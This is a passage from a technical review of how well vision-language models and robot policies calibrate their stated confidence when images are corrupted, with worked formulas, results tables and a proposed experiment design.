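In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) ran an early test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded. They gave each model 36 easy questions, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks, and asked it to state its confidence. They corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

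On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as severity rose, while confidence hardly moved. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but after some noise was added, it found nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. On the tricky questions, accuracy fell further, and ECE rose with severity for every model and every corruption. A linear fit to severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE, although each fit used only six points, each based on at most 29 answers. In the counting tasks, the models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true number 95% of the time, but in most conditions fewer than a quarter did. This was already true on clean images, so corruption could not make calibration much worse.

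The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly distorted, and Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded those cases from both accuracy and ECE. GPT-4 Vision refused far more of the tricky questions than of the easy ones and had the lowest ECE on the tricky ones. Refusing is sensible when an image is unreadable, but excluding refusals means that ECE at high severity covers fewer and probably easier questions. The models recognized blur more readily than noise, which they sometimes mistook for a pointillist painting, and visible corruption helps only if the model recognizes it as corruption.

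### Two comparisons in the training reward

Cui and colleagues tried to train models to lower their confidence when image quality drops. Their method, Ranking-Aware Calibration, uses group-relative policy optimization, as Hathidara's did. The model ends every attempt at a question with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, and training applies two penalties based on comparisons between these confidences.

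The first penalty, the ranking loss, compares a correct attempt *i* with a wrong attempt *j* at the same question:

ℓ_rank = max(0, 0.05 − (cᵢ − cⱼ)).

It is zero only if the correct attempt has at least 0.05 more confidence. Suppose a model reports 0.80 and 0.70 on two correct attempts, and 0.78 and 0.60 on two wrong ones:

| Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
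| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The ranking loss for the question is the average over the four pairs, 0.04.

The second penalty compares an attempt made with the clean image and one made with a corrupted copy:

ℓ_corr = max(0, c_corrupted − c_clean + m + αs).

Here *s* is the severity, from 0 to 1, *m* is the smallest acceptable fall in confidence, and α sets how much further confidence must fall as severity rises. With m = 0.05 and α = 0.20, for example, confidence must fall by at least 0.13 at severity 0.4 and 0.25 at severity 1. A model that reports 0.80 on the clean image and 0.75 at severity 0.4 incurs a loss of 0.08. If it reports 0.65 instead, the loss is zero. The full reward combines a reward for correctness, a reward for readable format, and the two penalties, weighted 0.2 for ranking and 0.3 for corruption.

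Both losses depend only on differences between confidences, so adding 0.1 to every reported confidence changes neither. A model that reports 0.95 on every correct answer and 0.90 on every wrong one has a ranking loss of zero, but if half its answers are wrong, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.425. The losses encourage higher confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones and a particular response to corruption, but neither ties confidence to a success rate.

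Cui and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a right-or-wrong label is a poor target because it is not a calibrated probability. But the Brier reward uses the same labels, and a model still maximizes its average reward by reporting its confidence honestly.

The corruption loss also requires confidence to fall even when the corruption does no harm. If a model answers just as well when an image is slightly noisy, the loss penalizes it for correctly keeping its confidence the same.

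### Lower error, but a similar rise

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and InternVL-3.5-8B on multiple-choice questions from three datasets covering science, geometry and multi-step reasoning, with eight attempts per question. They paired each clean image with a corrupted version, at severity 0.2 in 50% of pairs, 0.4 in 40% and 0.6 in 10%. They chose each corruption at random from eight types, all following the ImageNet-C recipe: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic warping and JPEG compression. From the mildest setting to the strongest, impulse noise rises from 3% of pixels to 27%, and JPEG quality falls from 25 to 7.

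The tests used the same eight corruptions on six multiple-choice benchmarks in mathematics, science and university subjects. Severity ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the top two levels were stronger than any used in training. In the table, "mild" is the average for severities 0.2 and 0.4, and "severe" is the average for 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is the rise in ECE from clean to severe, divided by 0.8, the average severity of the severe group.

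| Model and training | Accuracy, clean / severe | ECE, clean | ECE, mild | ECE, severe | Slope of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B, ordinary | 0.437 / 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.364 | 0.013 |
| with corruption loss | 0.529 / 0.509 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.024 |
| with ranking loss | 0.566 / 0.545 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.350 | 0.038 |
| with both | 0.552 / 0.533 | 0.303 | 0.309 | 0.320 | 0.021 |
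| Qwen-3B, ordinary | 0.527 / 0.500 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.342 | 0.029 |
| with corruption loss | 0.519 / 0.495 | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.028 |
| with ranking loss | 0.557 / 0.530 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.352 | 0.029 |
| with both | 0.590 / 0.568 | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.302 | 0.019 |
| Qwen-7B, ordinary | 0.630 / 0.618 | 0.323 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.021 |
| with corruption loss | 0.623 / 0.612 | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.314 | 0.019 |
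| with ranking loss | 0.660 / 0.648 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.350 | 0.021 |
| with both | 0.643 / 0.624 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.030 |

Training with both losses gave the lowest ECE for all three models in every severity group. In the 7B model, it lowered ECE from 0.323 to 0.270 on clean images and from 0.340 to 0.294 on severely corrupted ones. But it did not reliably slow the rise in ECE as severity increased. The slope became steeper in two models and flatter in one, and the paper reports no error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance.

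The corruption loss on its own had much the same effect. In both Qwen models, it reduced ECE by about 0.025 at every severity, including on clean images. In InternVL, it hardly changed ECE on clean images and raised it slightly on severely corrupted ones, although accuracy rose by seven to nine percentage points.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, these figures give the 7B model trained with both losses an average confidence of 0.913 on clean images and 0.918 on severely corrupted ones, compared with 0.953 and 0.958 after ordinary training. The losses seem to have lowered the model's confidence by about 0.04 on both sets of images, but not to have made it less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones.

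When trained with both losses, the other two models apparently became more confident on clean images. Average confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.86 in InternVL and from 0.85 to 0.88 in the 3B model, but their ECE fell because accuracy rose even more. In all three models, estimated confidence differed by less than 0.01 between clean and severely corrupted images, although the corruption loss was designed to make it fall. Some bins may have been underconfident, in which case true average confidence was lower than these estimates.

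Even after training, the reported confidences predicted success less well than a constant would have. With both losses, the 7B model's Brier score on clean images was 0.285. A forecaster that always reported the model's accuracy of 0.643 would have scored

0.643 × 0.357 = 0.230.

Under severe corruption, the model scored 0.313, which is worse than the constant forecast's 0.235. The other two models also did worse than a constant forecast.

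With the ranking loss alone, both Qwen models differ from their ordinarily trained versions by exactly 0.030 in accuracy, 0.010 in ECE and 0.010 in Brier score, whether the images are clean, mildly degraded or severely degraded. Separate training runs rarely differ so evenly, so these results need an independent check. The results for both losses together do not show this pattern.

Cui and colleagues also varied the weights of the two losses in the 7B model and chose the values that worked best on the same six benchmarks, which probably makes the final results look somewhat better than they should. The choice matters, since raising the weight of the corruption loss from 0.3 to 0.4 cut accuracy to 0.589 and made ECE rise again.

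### Mild corruption in training worked best

To find out how much corruption to use in training, Cui and colleagues trained five more versions of the 7B model, each with a single severity between 0.2 and 1. The versions trained at 0.2 and 0.4 had lower ECE and Brier scores at every test severity than those trained at 0.6 or above. Training at 0.2 also preserved the most accuracy. Even on the most degraded images, a model trained on mildly degraded images was therefore better calibrated than one trained at the matching severity.

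Cui and colleagues suggest that heavy corruption destroys too much of the image to provide a stable training signal, and can leave the model underconfident. Another possible explanation is their corruption loss, which requires a larger fall in confidence as severity increases (0.09 at severity 0.2 and 0.25 at severity 1 in the earlier example). Yet the ordinary 7B model's accuracy fell by only about 0.01 between clean and severely corrupted images. Training at high severity therefore combined worse images with a required fall in confidence that was further from the actual fall in accuracy. Repeating the experiment with the same required fall at every severity would separate the two effects.

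This experiment is also the study's best evidence that calibration can carry over to conditions absent from training. The benefit of training at severity 0.2 persisted at severities up to 1, even though that version of the model was not trained on them. But all the tests used the same eight kinds of corruption as the training, and none used a new kind, such as motion blur or an object covering part of the lens. Cui and colleagues leave unseen degradations to future work.

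The tests were also a weak test of calibration, because accuracy hardly fell. If an overconfident model's accuracy drops from 0.630 to 0.618 and its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by only 0.012. Accuracy may have held up because some questions can be answered largely from the text and the options, and others from an image that is still legible at full severity. Each test is also a single multiple-choice question, not an episode of many steps.

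The paper doesn't state whether ordinary training included corrupted images, but it describes ordinary training as the ranking method with its weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. This suggests that all four versions were trained on the corrupted images. If so, the experiment isolates the effect of the two losses, but it can't show whether calibration learned on clean images alone would survive corruption, which is the question most relevant to calibration transfer.

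### Taking the image away

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) come closer to that missing comparison in *VL-Calibration*. One of their baselines is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model trained with the Brier reward, which has no term for corrupted images. They removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, and compared average confidence with and without them.

| Training | Confidence with image | Confidence without image | Fall |
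|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| Brier reward | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
| Full method | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

The Brier-trained model lowered its confidence more than the untrained model did, even though its reward never compared clean images with degraded ones. This suggests that a calibration reward can teach some sensitivity to missing evidence. But its average confidence was still 0.532 on problems that Xiao and colleagues consider unanswerable without the image. They do not report accuracy in this condition, so the exact calibration error is unknown. The model was not well calibrated even with the images intact, as its average ECE over thirteen benchmarks was 0.167.

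The full method has the model report two confidences, one in what it saw (*v*) and one in its reasoning (*r*), and combines them as 2*vr* / (*v* + *r*). If *v* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.9, the result is 0.45, so a poor view lowers the combined confidence even when the reasoning seems sound. There are no labels for how well the model saw, so Xiao and colleagues estimate this by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the model's word probabilities for its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combine this measure with how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words, since a wide spread suggests doubt.

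Asking for two confidences lowered average ECE only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.164. Adding the estimated target for visual confidence lowered it to 0.121, and changing how training penalizes doubtful words lowered it further to 0.098. The image-removal test covered only the complete method, so it is unclear which part made the model respond so strongly.

A missing image is the easiest corruption to detect, and a model that responds to it may still miss a blurred label. Newer calibration rewards have not been tested on such subtle corruption either. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cut ECE from 0.272 to 0.085 on yes-or-no questions about the objects in an image, but did not corrupt the images.

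### When accuracy collapses

Low light can make a model fail most of the time, which the corruptions in the Ranking-Aware Calibration tests did not do. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, without further training. The models had to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. They were also tested on versions of the photographs with six kinds of degradation that imitate phone-camera problems (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and reduced resolution), each at three severities.

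Ferdous compared stated confidence with internal confidence, the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Like a policy's action probabilities, internal confidence need not match the chance of success. Measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which Borszukovszki and colleagues did not have.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The number of wrong answers is approximate.

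| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severely reduced resolution | 0.92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the conditions with seven or eight errors, internal confidence had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The same is true on clean images, the contrast Ferdous emphasizes, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it rests on a single wrong answer. Resampling the same 100 answers can't show how a different error would have scored.

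The advantage disappeared in severe low light, which reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and internal confidence by 0.057, so ECE was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for internal confidence. Internal confidence no longer reliably ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.62.

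SmolVLM followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, but its average internal confidence fell only from 0.935 to 0.838, and its AUROC dropped to 0.54. It produced a readable stated confidence in only one of fifteen trial attempts. In milder conditions, its internal confidence ranked answers less well than Qwen2-VL's, and several results could be due to chance.

Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence by temperature scaling. On clean images, the model was slightly underconfident: it usually stated a confidence of about 0.90 but answered 99% of questions correctly. The fitted temperature was therefore 0.5, which raises a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99. This lowered ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756 because it made an already overconfident model more confident.

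Ferdous explains the failure by noting that rescaling a nearly constant signal can't add information to it. The direction of the correction also matters, because raising a constant confidence of 0.90 to 0.99 helps only when accuracy is above 0.945, the midpoint. The results roughly match this threshold. The correction reduced ECE in every condition with accuracy of at least 0.95, but increased it in five of the six conditions with accuracy of 0.93 or lower. The five were severe glare, severe motion blur, severely reduced resolution and two levels of low light.

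The study used one kind of question and one set of 100 photographs, and Qwen2-VL might have given more varied confidences under a different instruction. Ferdous did not train either model with a calibration reward, so the results don't show how a model trained with one would respond to the same darkness. For systems that may receive very dark images, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing the image to the model. This check can measure brightness directly, so it would still work when the model's confidence does not respond to the darkness.

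## Robot policies under changed cameras, scenes and sensors

A forecast of failure is most useful before the episode ends, because a robot arm can drop a cup or knock over a bottle. Researchers have tried several ways to forecast success partway through an episode, mostly for vision-language-action models. The policies they tested learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning agents. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the camera, lighting, sensor noise and layout, but they refitted their confidence estimates to the new conditions before testing them. Their results therefore don't measure whether the original calibration holds under those conditions.

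### Confidence from action probabilities

Some vision-language-action models choose movements the way a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement by seven numbers, one of which opens or closes the gripper. It divides the range of each number into bins and assigns a probability to every bin. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the seven chosen bins:

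c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_d(k),

where p_d(k) is the probability of bin k for number d. If six of the chosen bins have probability 0.9 and the seventh has 0.2, the confidence is 0.8. Like any action probability, this need not match the policy's chance of completing the task.

Zollo and Zemel tested four families of imitation-trained policies in the LIBERO simulator, with 500 episodes for each set of tasks. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the ECE of confidence before the first movement tended to be lower on tasks where the policy succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. One explanation Zollo and Zemel suggest is that OpenVLA and MolmoAct assign probabilities directly to movements, while UniVLA and NORA assign them to compressed codes.

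Calibration also changed during an episode, improving until about halfway and then levelling off or getting worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed episodes was also widest around then. At the start, the robot has seen little. Near the end, a policy may still strongly favour its next movement after a mistake it can't undo, so its confidence stays high when its chance of success is close to zero. Averaging the confidences from all steps so far separated failures from successes better and improved the Brier score, but it still gave failures far too much confidence and generally raised ECE.

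In one of two corrections they tried, Zollo and Zemel averaged the policy's confidence over 20 rephrasings of each instruction, written by a language model, while the robot followed the original wording. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in five of six comparisons, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The method can remove variation in confidence caused by wording, but all 20 versions use the same camera image, so a dirty lens would affect them all.

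The other correction builds on Platt scaling, which converts a score c into a probability,

1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β)),

with α and β fitted to labelled episodes. The seven numbers that describe a movement differed in ECE by up to a factor of two, so Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate α and β for each and averaged the results. In some cases, ECE was almost 20% lower than with a single α and β. They fitted the correction on a random fifth of the episodes and tested it on the rest, so both sets came from the same undisturbed scenes. They describe their experiments as mostly in-distribution and propose lighting changes and distracting objects as future tests.

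### Training the action probabilities on outcomes

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) adapted OpenVLA so that its action probabilities would be lower in episodes that fail. The starting policy had learned by imitation, and the extra training used recorded successes and failures but did not reward the policy for succeeding, so neither stage was reinforcement learning.

Each training example pairs a moment from a successful episode with one from a failed attempt at the same task, after nearly the same fraction of the episode. If the average action probabilities at the two moments are c⁺ and c⁻, the loss is

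[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]².

If the successful episode has a value of 0.75 and the failed one 0.70, the loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The loss is zero when the successful episode leads by at least 0.2. Like the ranking loss for vision-language models, it targets discrimination rather than calibration.

Godwin tested the result on 100 starting arrangements of objects not used in training. Before the adaptation, the lowest of the seven action probabilities ranked failures slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449, but afterwards it reached 0.733. A simple linear predictor trained on the unadapted policy's internal features reached 0.644. The adapted policy's average action probability scored 0.739, but its lead over the linear predictor could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20.

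The adaptation may also have made the robot slightly worse at its tasks, because the probabilities that express confidence also determine its movements. The original policy completed 58 of 100 tests, and three adapted versions completed 58, 54 and 53. With so few tests, the average fall of three percentage points could be chance. Godwin suggests that the training may have changed which movements the policy prefers, or discouraged correct movements in failed episodes. The linear predictor avoids this risk because it leaves the policy unchanged. Godwin did not test calibration, alarms or changed environments.

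### A predictor trained on its own later forecasts

The usual way to train a separate predictor is to move its forecast at every step towards the episode's final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead train most forecasts on the predictor's own forecast one step later. This temporal-difference method uses the property that a correct forecast equals the average of the forecasts that follow it. The method has four steps:

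1. Run the unchanged policy and label each recorded episode 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. Create a predictor f, which estimates the chance of success from the history h so far, and a temporarily frozen copy of it, f⁻.
3. Move f's forecast at the last step towards the outcome Y, and its forecast at every earlier step towards the frozen copy's forecast for the next step.
4. Repeat over many episodes, replacing the frozen copy with the latest version of f from time to time.

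For an episode of T steps, the predictor minimizes

Σ_{t<T} (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − Y)².

Information about the outcome enters at the last step and spreads to earlier steps as training continues. Freezing the copy keeps the targets from changing with every update.

Temporal-difference training can make better use of limited data. Suppose a robot picks up a cup in 100 episodes and goes on to complete its task in 80 of them. In ten episodes it approaches from the left, and it completes the task in only five of those. Training directly on outcomes forecasts a 0.5 chance of success for the left-hand approach. With temporal-difference training, the forecast is 0.8 if the predictor treats all 100 grasps alike, because it learns from what happened after every grasp. The forecast of 0.8 is better if the direction of approach makes no difference once the robot holds the cup. If approaching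 from the left leaves a weak grip that the predictor can't detect, 0.5 may be closer to the truth.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared the methods on imitation-trained policies in LIBERO and on recordings from two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. The table shows results on tasks the predictor had not trained on, averaged over 21 random choices of tasks. Both versions use SAFE's network with memory and read the policy's internal features, but one learns from final outcomes and the other learns by the temporal-difference (TD) method.

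| Policy and setting | Brier, outcomes | Brier, TD | AUROC, outcomes | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

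The temporal-difference method improved the Brier score in five of the six settings but AUROC in only three, so some of its gains probably came from better calibration rather than better discrimination. With a simpler network without memory, it again improved the Brier score in five settings but lowered AUROC in all six.

UniVLA succeeded in 90.6% of its LIBERO episodes. A constant forecast of 0.906 would therefore score about 0.085 over all ten tasks, better than the 0.100 in the table. The comparison is rough because the table covers only tasks held out from training.

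Predictors that used only the action probabilities improved on both measures in all five settings where those probabilities were available. The average action probability, used without training on outcomes, had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.48 on unseen tasks.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the predictor to guide OpenVLA. At each step, the policy proposed ten actions, a simulator computed the immediate result of each, and the robot took the action with the best forecast. On three unseen tasks, this raised the success rate to 55% with the temporal-difference predictor and 50% with one trained on outcomes. But the predictor was trained on episodes in which it did not influence the robot. Using it to help choose actions changes the success rate, so its calibration has to be checked again.

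New tasks shift the distribution but leave the robot and its camera unchanged. A more severe test applied a predictor trained in the LIBERO simulator to the real WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score 0.413, compared with 0.73 and 0.192 for a predictor trained on the WidowX. Always reporting 0.5 would have given a better Brier score, 0.25. The test changed the robot, the tasks and the images together, so it can't show how much of the drop in performance came from the images.

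### Familiarity as a sign of success

Huang and colleagues estimate success from how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations. They tested it on two imitation-trained policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The method seems well suited to corrupted images, which often look unfamiliar.

The method uses random numbers to measure how familiar a situation is. It assigns each moment in the demonstrations a list of 64 coin flips, coded as 1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal features. If a situation occurs once, the network can memorize its list, and the average square of its outputs is 1. If the same situation occurs 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is their average, and the expected square falls to 1/100. The expected square for a situation that occurs n times is 1/n, so a large output means an unfamiliar situation.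 The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something.

The method then takes the average or the maximum of these scores over the episode so far. Platt scaling, fitted on a small set of labelled successes and failures, converts the result into a probability of success. The sign of its slope is fixed, so less familiar episodes never get higher confidence than more familiar ones.

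This approach assumes that familiar situations are more likely to end in success, and corruption can break that assumption. A new tablecloth may look unfamiliar without affecting the robot, while a false but ordinary-looking sensor reading may cause a failure. The coin-flip calculation applies only to situations that occurred at least once. For an image unlike any in the demonstrations, the output depends on how the network generalizes and is not guaranteed to be large.

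In ordinary LIBERO scenes, the method's predictions for π0.5 had a Brier score of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.876 halfway through an episode. A linear predictor trained on labelled episodes scored 0.072 and 0.731. A constant forecast had a worse Brier score, 0.094, but the lowest ECE, 0.017. The method's ECE was 0.062.

The halfway results may be too favourable, because Huang and colleagues calculate the halfway point of a successful episode from the time when the robot succeeded. Since failures in LIBERO run longer, the step number at that point can partly reveal the outcome. For OpenVLA-OFT, the Brier score was 0.107 with the step number and 0.166 without it, while a constant forecast for each set of tasks would have scored about 0.170. Knowing the stage of a task should also improve forecasts legitimately, but the experiment can't separate that benefit from the effect of revealing the outcome.

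The method also performed worse on a real Franka arm. Huang and colleagues recorded 151 episodes of three tasks: placing a cup, putting a toy duck in a cooker and folding a towel. The Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always reporting each task's success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

### Moved cameras, changed light and sensor noise

The most relevant tests use LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO simulator that separately changes the camera, lighting, sensor noise, object layout and other conditions. Moving the camera or adding noise to the image resembles corrupting an observation because the objects stay where they were, whereas a new layout changes the state itself.

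The table shows forecasts made from the first observation alone. The constant forecast always reports the success rate for that policy and condition.

| Policy and change | Success rate | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, camera | 3.2% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, lighting | 34.6% | 0.232 | 0.226 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, sensor noise | 17.1% | 0.142 | 0.142 |
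| OpenVLA-OFT, layout | 49.7% | 0.242 | 0.250 |
| π0.5, camera | 16.4% | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| π0.5, lighting | 96.3% | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| π0.5, sensor noise | 20.7% | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| π0.5, layout | 79.8% | 0.163 | 0.161 |

In ordinary scenes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 78% of the time and π0.5 91%. Moving the camera made both fail in most episodes. If OpenVLA-OFT's confidence had stayed at 0.78, it would have been 0.75 too high. The published ECE in that condition is 0.002 because Huang and colleagues had refitted the Platt scaling on labelled episodes from the shifted test suite. The refit could lower confidence to match the new success rate even if the familiarity score had not changed when the camera moved.

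After refitting, the forecasts were still no better than a constant in most conditions. The shift was only part of the cause, since first-observation forecasts for OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.161 even in ordinary scenes, where constant forecasts would have scored about 0.163. The first image seems to have contained little information about which episodes would succeed, with or without the changes.

The two policies also responded differently to new lighting, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than half but did no apparent harm to π0.5. A rule that lowers confidence whenever the light changes would therefore help calibrate OpenVLA-OFT but make π0.5 underconfident.

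Forecasts made halfway through an episode looked much better. Under sensor noise, the Brier score fell to 0.023 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.046 for π0.5. Across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, forecasts for OpenVLA-OFT averaged 0.033, compared with 0.175 for Zollo and Zemel's rephrasing method. The halfway point was located in the same way as before, so differences in episode length may again have improved these scores.

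An average score can also look good despite a few very confident errors. Under one semantic change in LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of the simulator, π0.5 still succeeded in 97% of episodes. The Brier score was about 0.03 both at the start and halfway through, but the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily, rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small number of overconfident failures caused this.

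### Alarms set on successful runs

A robot needs a rule for when a low forecast should stop it. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues follow SAFE and set the limit from successful episodes. Their failure score is 1 − f, where f is the forecast of success. They average this score at each step over one group of successful episodes and measure how far individual episodes stray from the average. A second group determines how wide the allowed band must be. The limit at step t is

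δₜ = μₜ + h sₜ,

where μₜ is the average score, sₜ is the spread at that step, and h sets the width. An alarm sounds when the failure score exceeds δₜ. With a 10% error setting, a new successful episode has at most a 10% chance of setting off an alarm at any point.

The limit on the failure score has to allow for temporary trouble. In one LIBERO episode, the score rose when the robot struggled to drop a can of soup into a basket, then fell when the robot recovered and completed the task.

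Like other conformal guarantees, the limit on false alarms requires new successful episodes to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates under changed cameras or lighting in their main experiments. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 successful episodes have failure scores above the detector's threshold, and another 30 have scores less than 0.1 below it. If new lighting adds 0.1 to every score without affecting the robot, false alarms rise from 10 to 40. If it lowers every score instead, false alarms become rarer, but the detector also misses more failures.

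The share of alarms that are false also depends on the success rate. Suppose a detector flags 10% of successes and 60% of failures. At π0.5's ordinary success rate of 91%, about 63% of its alarms would be false. At its 21% success rate under sensor noise, only about 4% would be false if the detector flagged successes and failures at the same rates as before. An operator would have more reason to trust each alarm, but the detector would miss about 32 failures per 100 episodes.

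Zollo and Zemel illustrate another rule with a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. The robot stops if it is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that point in the task. In one episode, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, it would have stopped the robot unnecessarily, during a grasp in a successful attempt. If someone recalculates the confidence cutoff after conditions change, a tenth of episodes will still fall below it at each point, even if nearly all episodes are going to fail.

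Huang and colleagues tested whether their confidence estimates could be used to decide when π0.5 should briefly hand control to an expert policy. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 episodes. The success rate rose to 94.7% when the expert intervened in the 10% of episodes with the highest peak risk, compared with 89.7% when it intervened in a random 9%. Success was lower than 94.7% when the expert intervened more often, at 92.0% with intervention in 30% of episodes and 92.3% with intervention in all of them.

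The riskiest 10% were chosen by ranking complete recordings of the test episodes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would work in ordinary scenes or with a moved camera.

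## What a convincing test of transfer would have to show

No published experiment trains an agent with a calibration reward on clean observations, then tests it over whole episodes under corruption severe enough to make it fail. An experiment that did this could use a vision-language model to carry out household tasks in a simulator. At every step, the model would receive a camera image, then write an action and its estimate of the probability that the episode will succeed. It should succeed in about 85% of episodes on clean images, so that corruption can lower its success rate by a large amount.

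### Four agents

The experiment trains four agents from the same starting model, on the same tasks and for the same number of episodes.

| Agent | Calibration reward | Images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | no | clean |
| Clean rewarded | yes | clean |
| Mixed control | no | half clean, half corrupted |
| Mixed rewarded | yes | half clean, half corrupted |

All four agents receive a reward for completing the task and for writing a readable number. The rewarded agents also receive 1 − (c − Y)² at each step, where c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome of the episode. Training should apply this term only to the confidence number and the success reward only to the action, as Ma and colleagues do, because a combined reward could change how the agent acts. Suppose the combined reward is Y minus the average squared error over 20 steps. A plan that succeeds 80% of the time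 but leaves the outcome open until the end would receive 0.64 on average, less than the 0.74 for a plan that succeeds 75% of the time but settles the outcome after the first step.

The mixed agents train with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, fog and reduced contrast. The tests use clean images, those four corruptions and four that no agent has trained on: motion blur, low light, a leaf over part of the lens, and a camera that sometimes repeats an earlier image. The new corruptions should differ in character from the training ones, since Salvador and colleagues improved calibration on several other shifts by calibrating on pixelation alone. The repeated image is a hard case because it looks normal.

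Each corruption has three severities, chosen in a pilot run on separate tasks so that the clean control's success rate falls to about 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. This makes moderate blur comparable with moderate fog. The kind and severity of corruption stay the same throughout an episode. Simulator results would still need a follow-up with a physical camera, for the same reason that Roschewitz and colleagues tested classifiers on natural shifts.

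A convincing test would compare the two agents trained only on clean images when both receive corrupted ones. Every corruption is new to them, and their training differs only in the calibration reward. The rewarded agent's calibration error should stay about as low as it was on clean images, and below the control's. Suppose corruption raises ECE from 0.30 to 0.50 in the control and from 0.05 to 0.25 in the rewarded agent. The rewarded agent's error is still 0.25 lower than the control's, but it is five times as large as it was on clean images, so its calibration has not transferred.

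Comparison with the mixed agents helps explain such a failure. If the mixed rewarded agent is calibrated in fog and the clean rewarded agent is not, fog leaves enough of a trace in the images to learn from, but clean training did not teach the agent to use it. If both are overconfident, the corruption may be undetectable, as in the sorting example. The mixed control shows how much practice with corrupted images helps without any calibration reward.

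### What each control rules out

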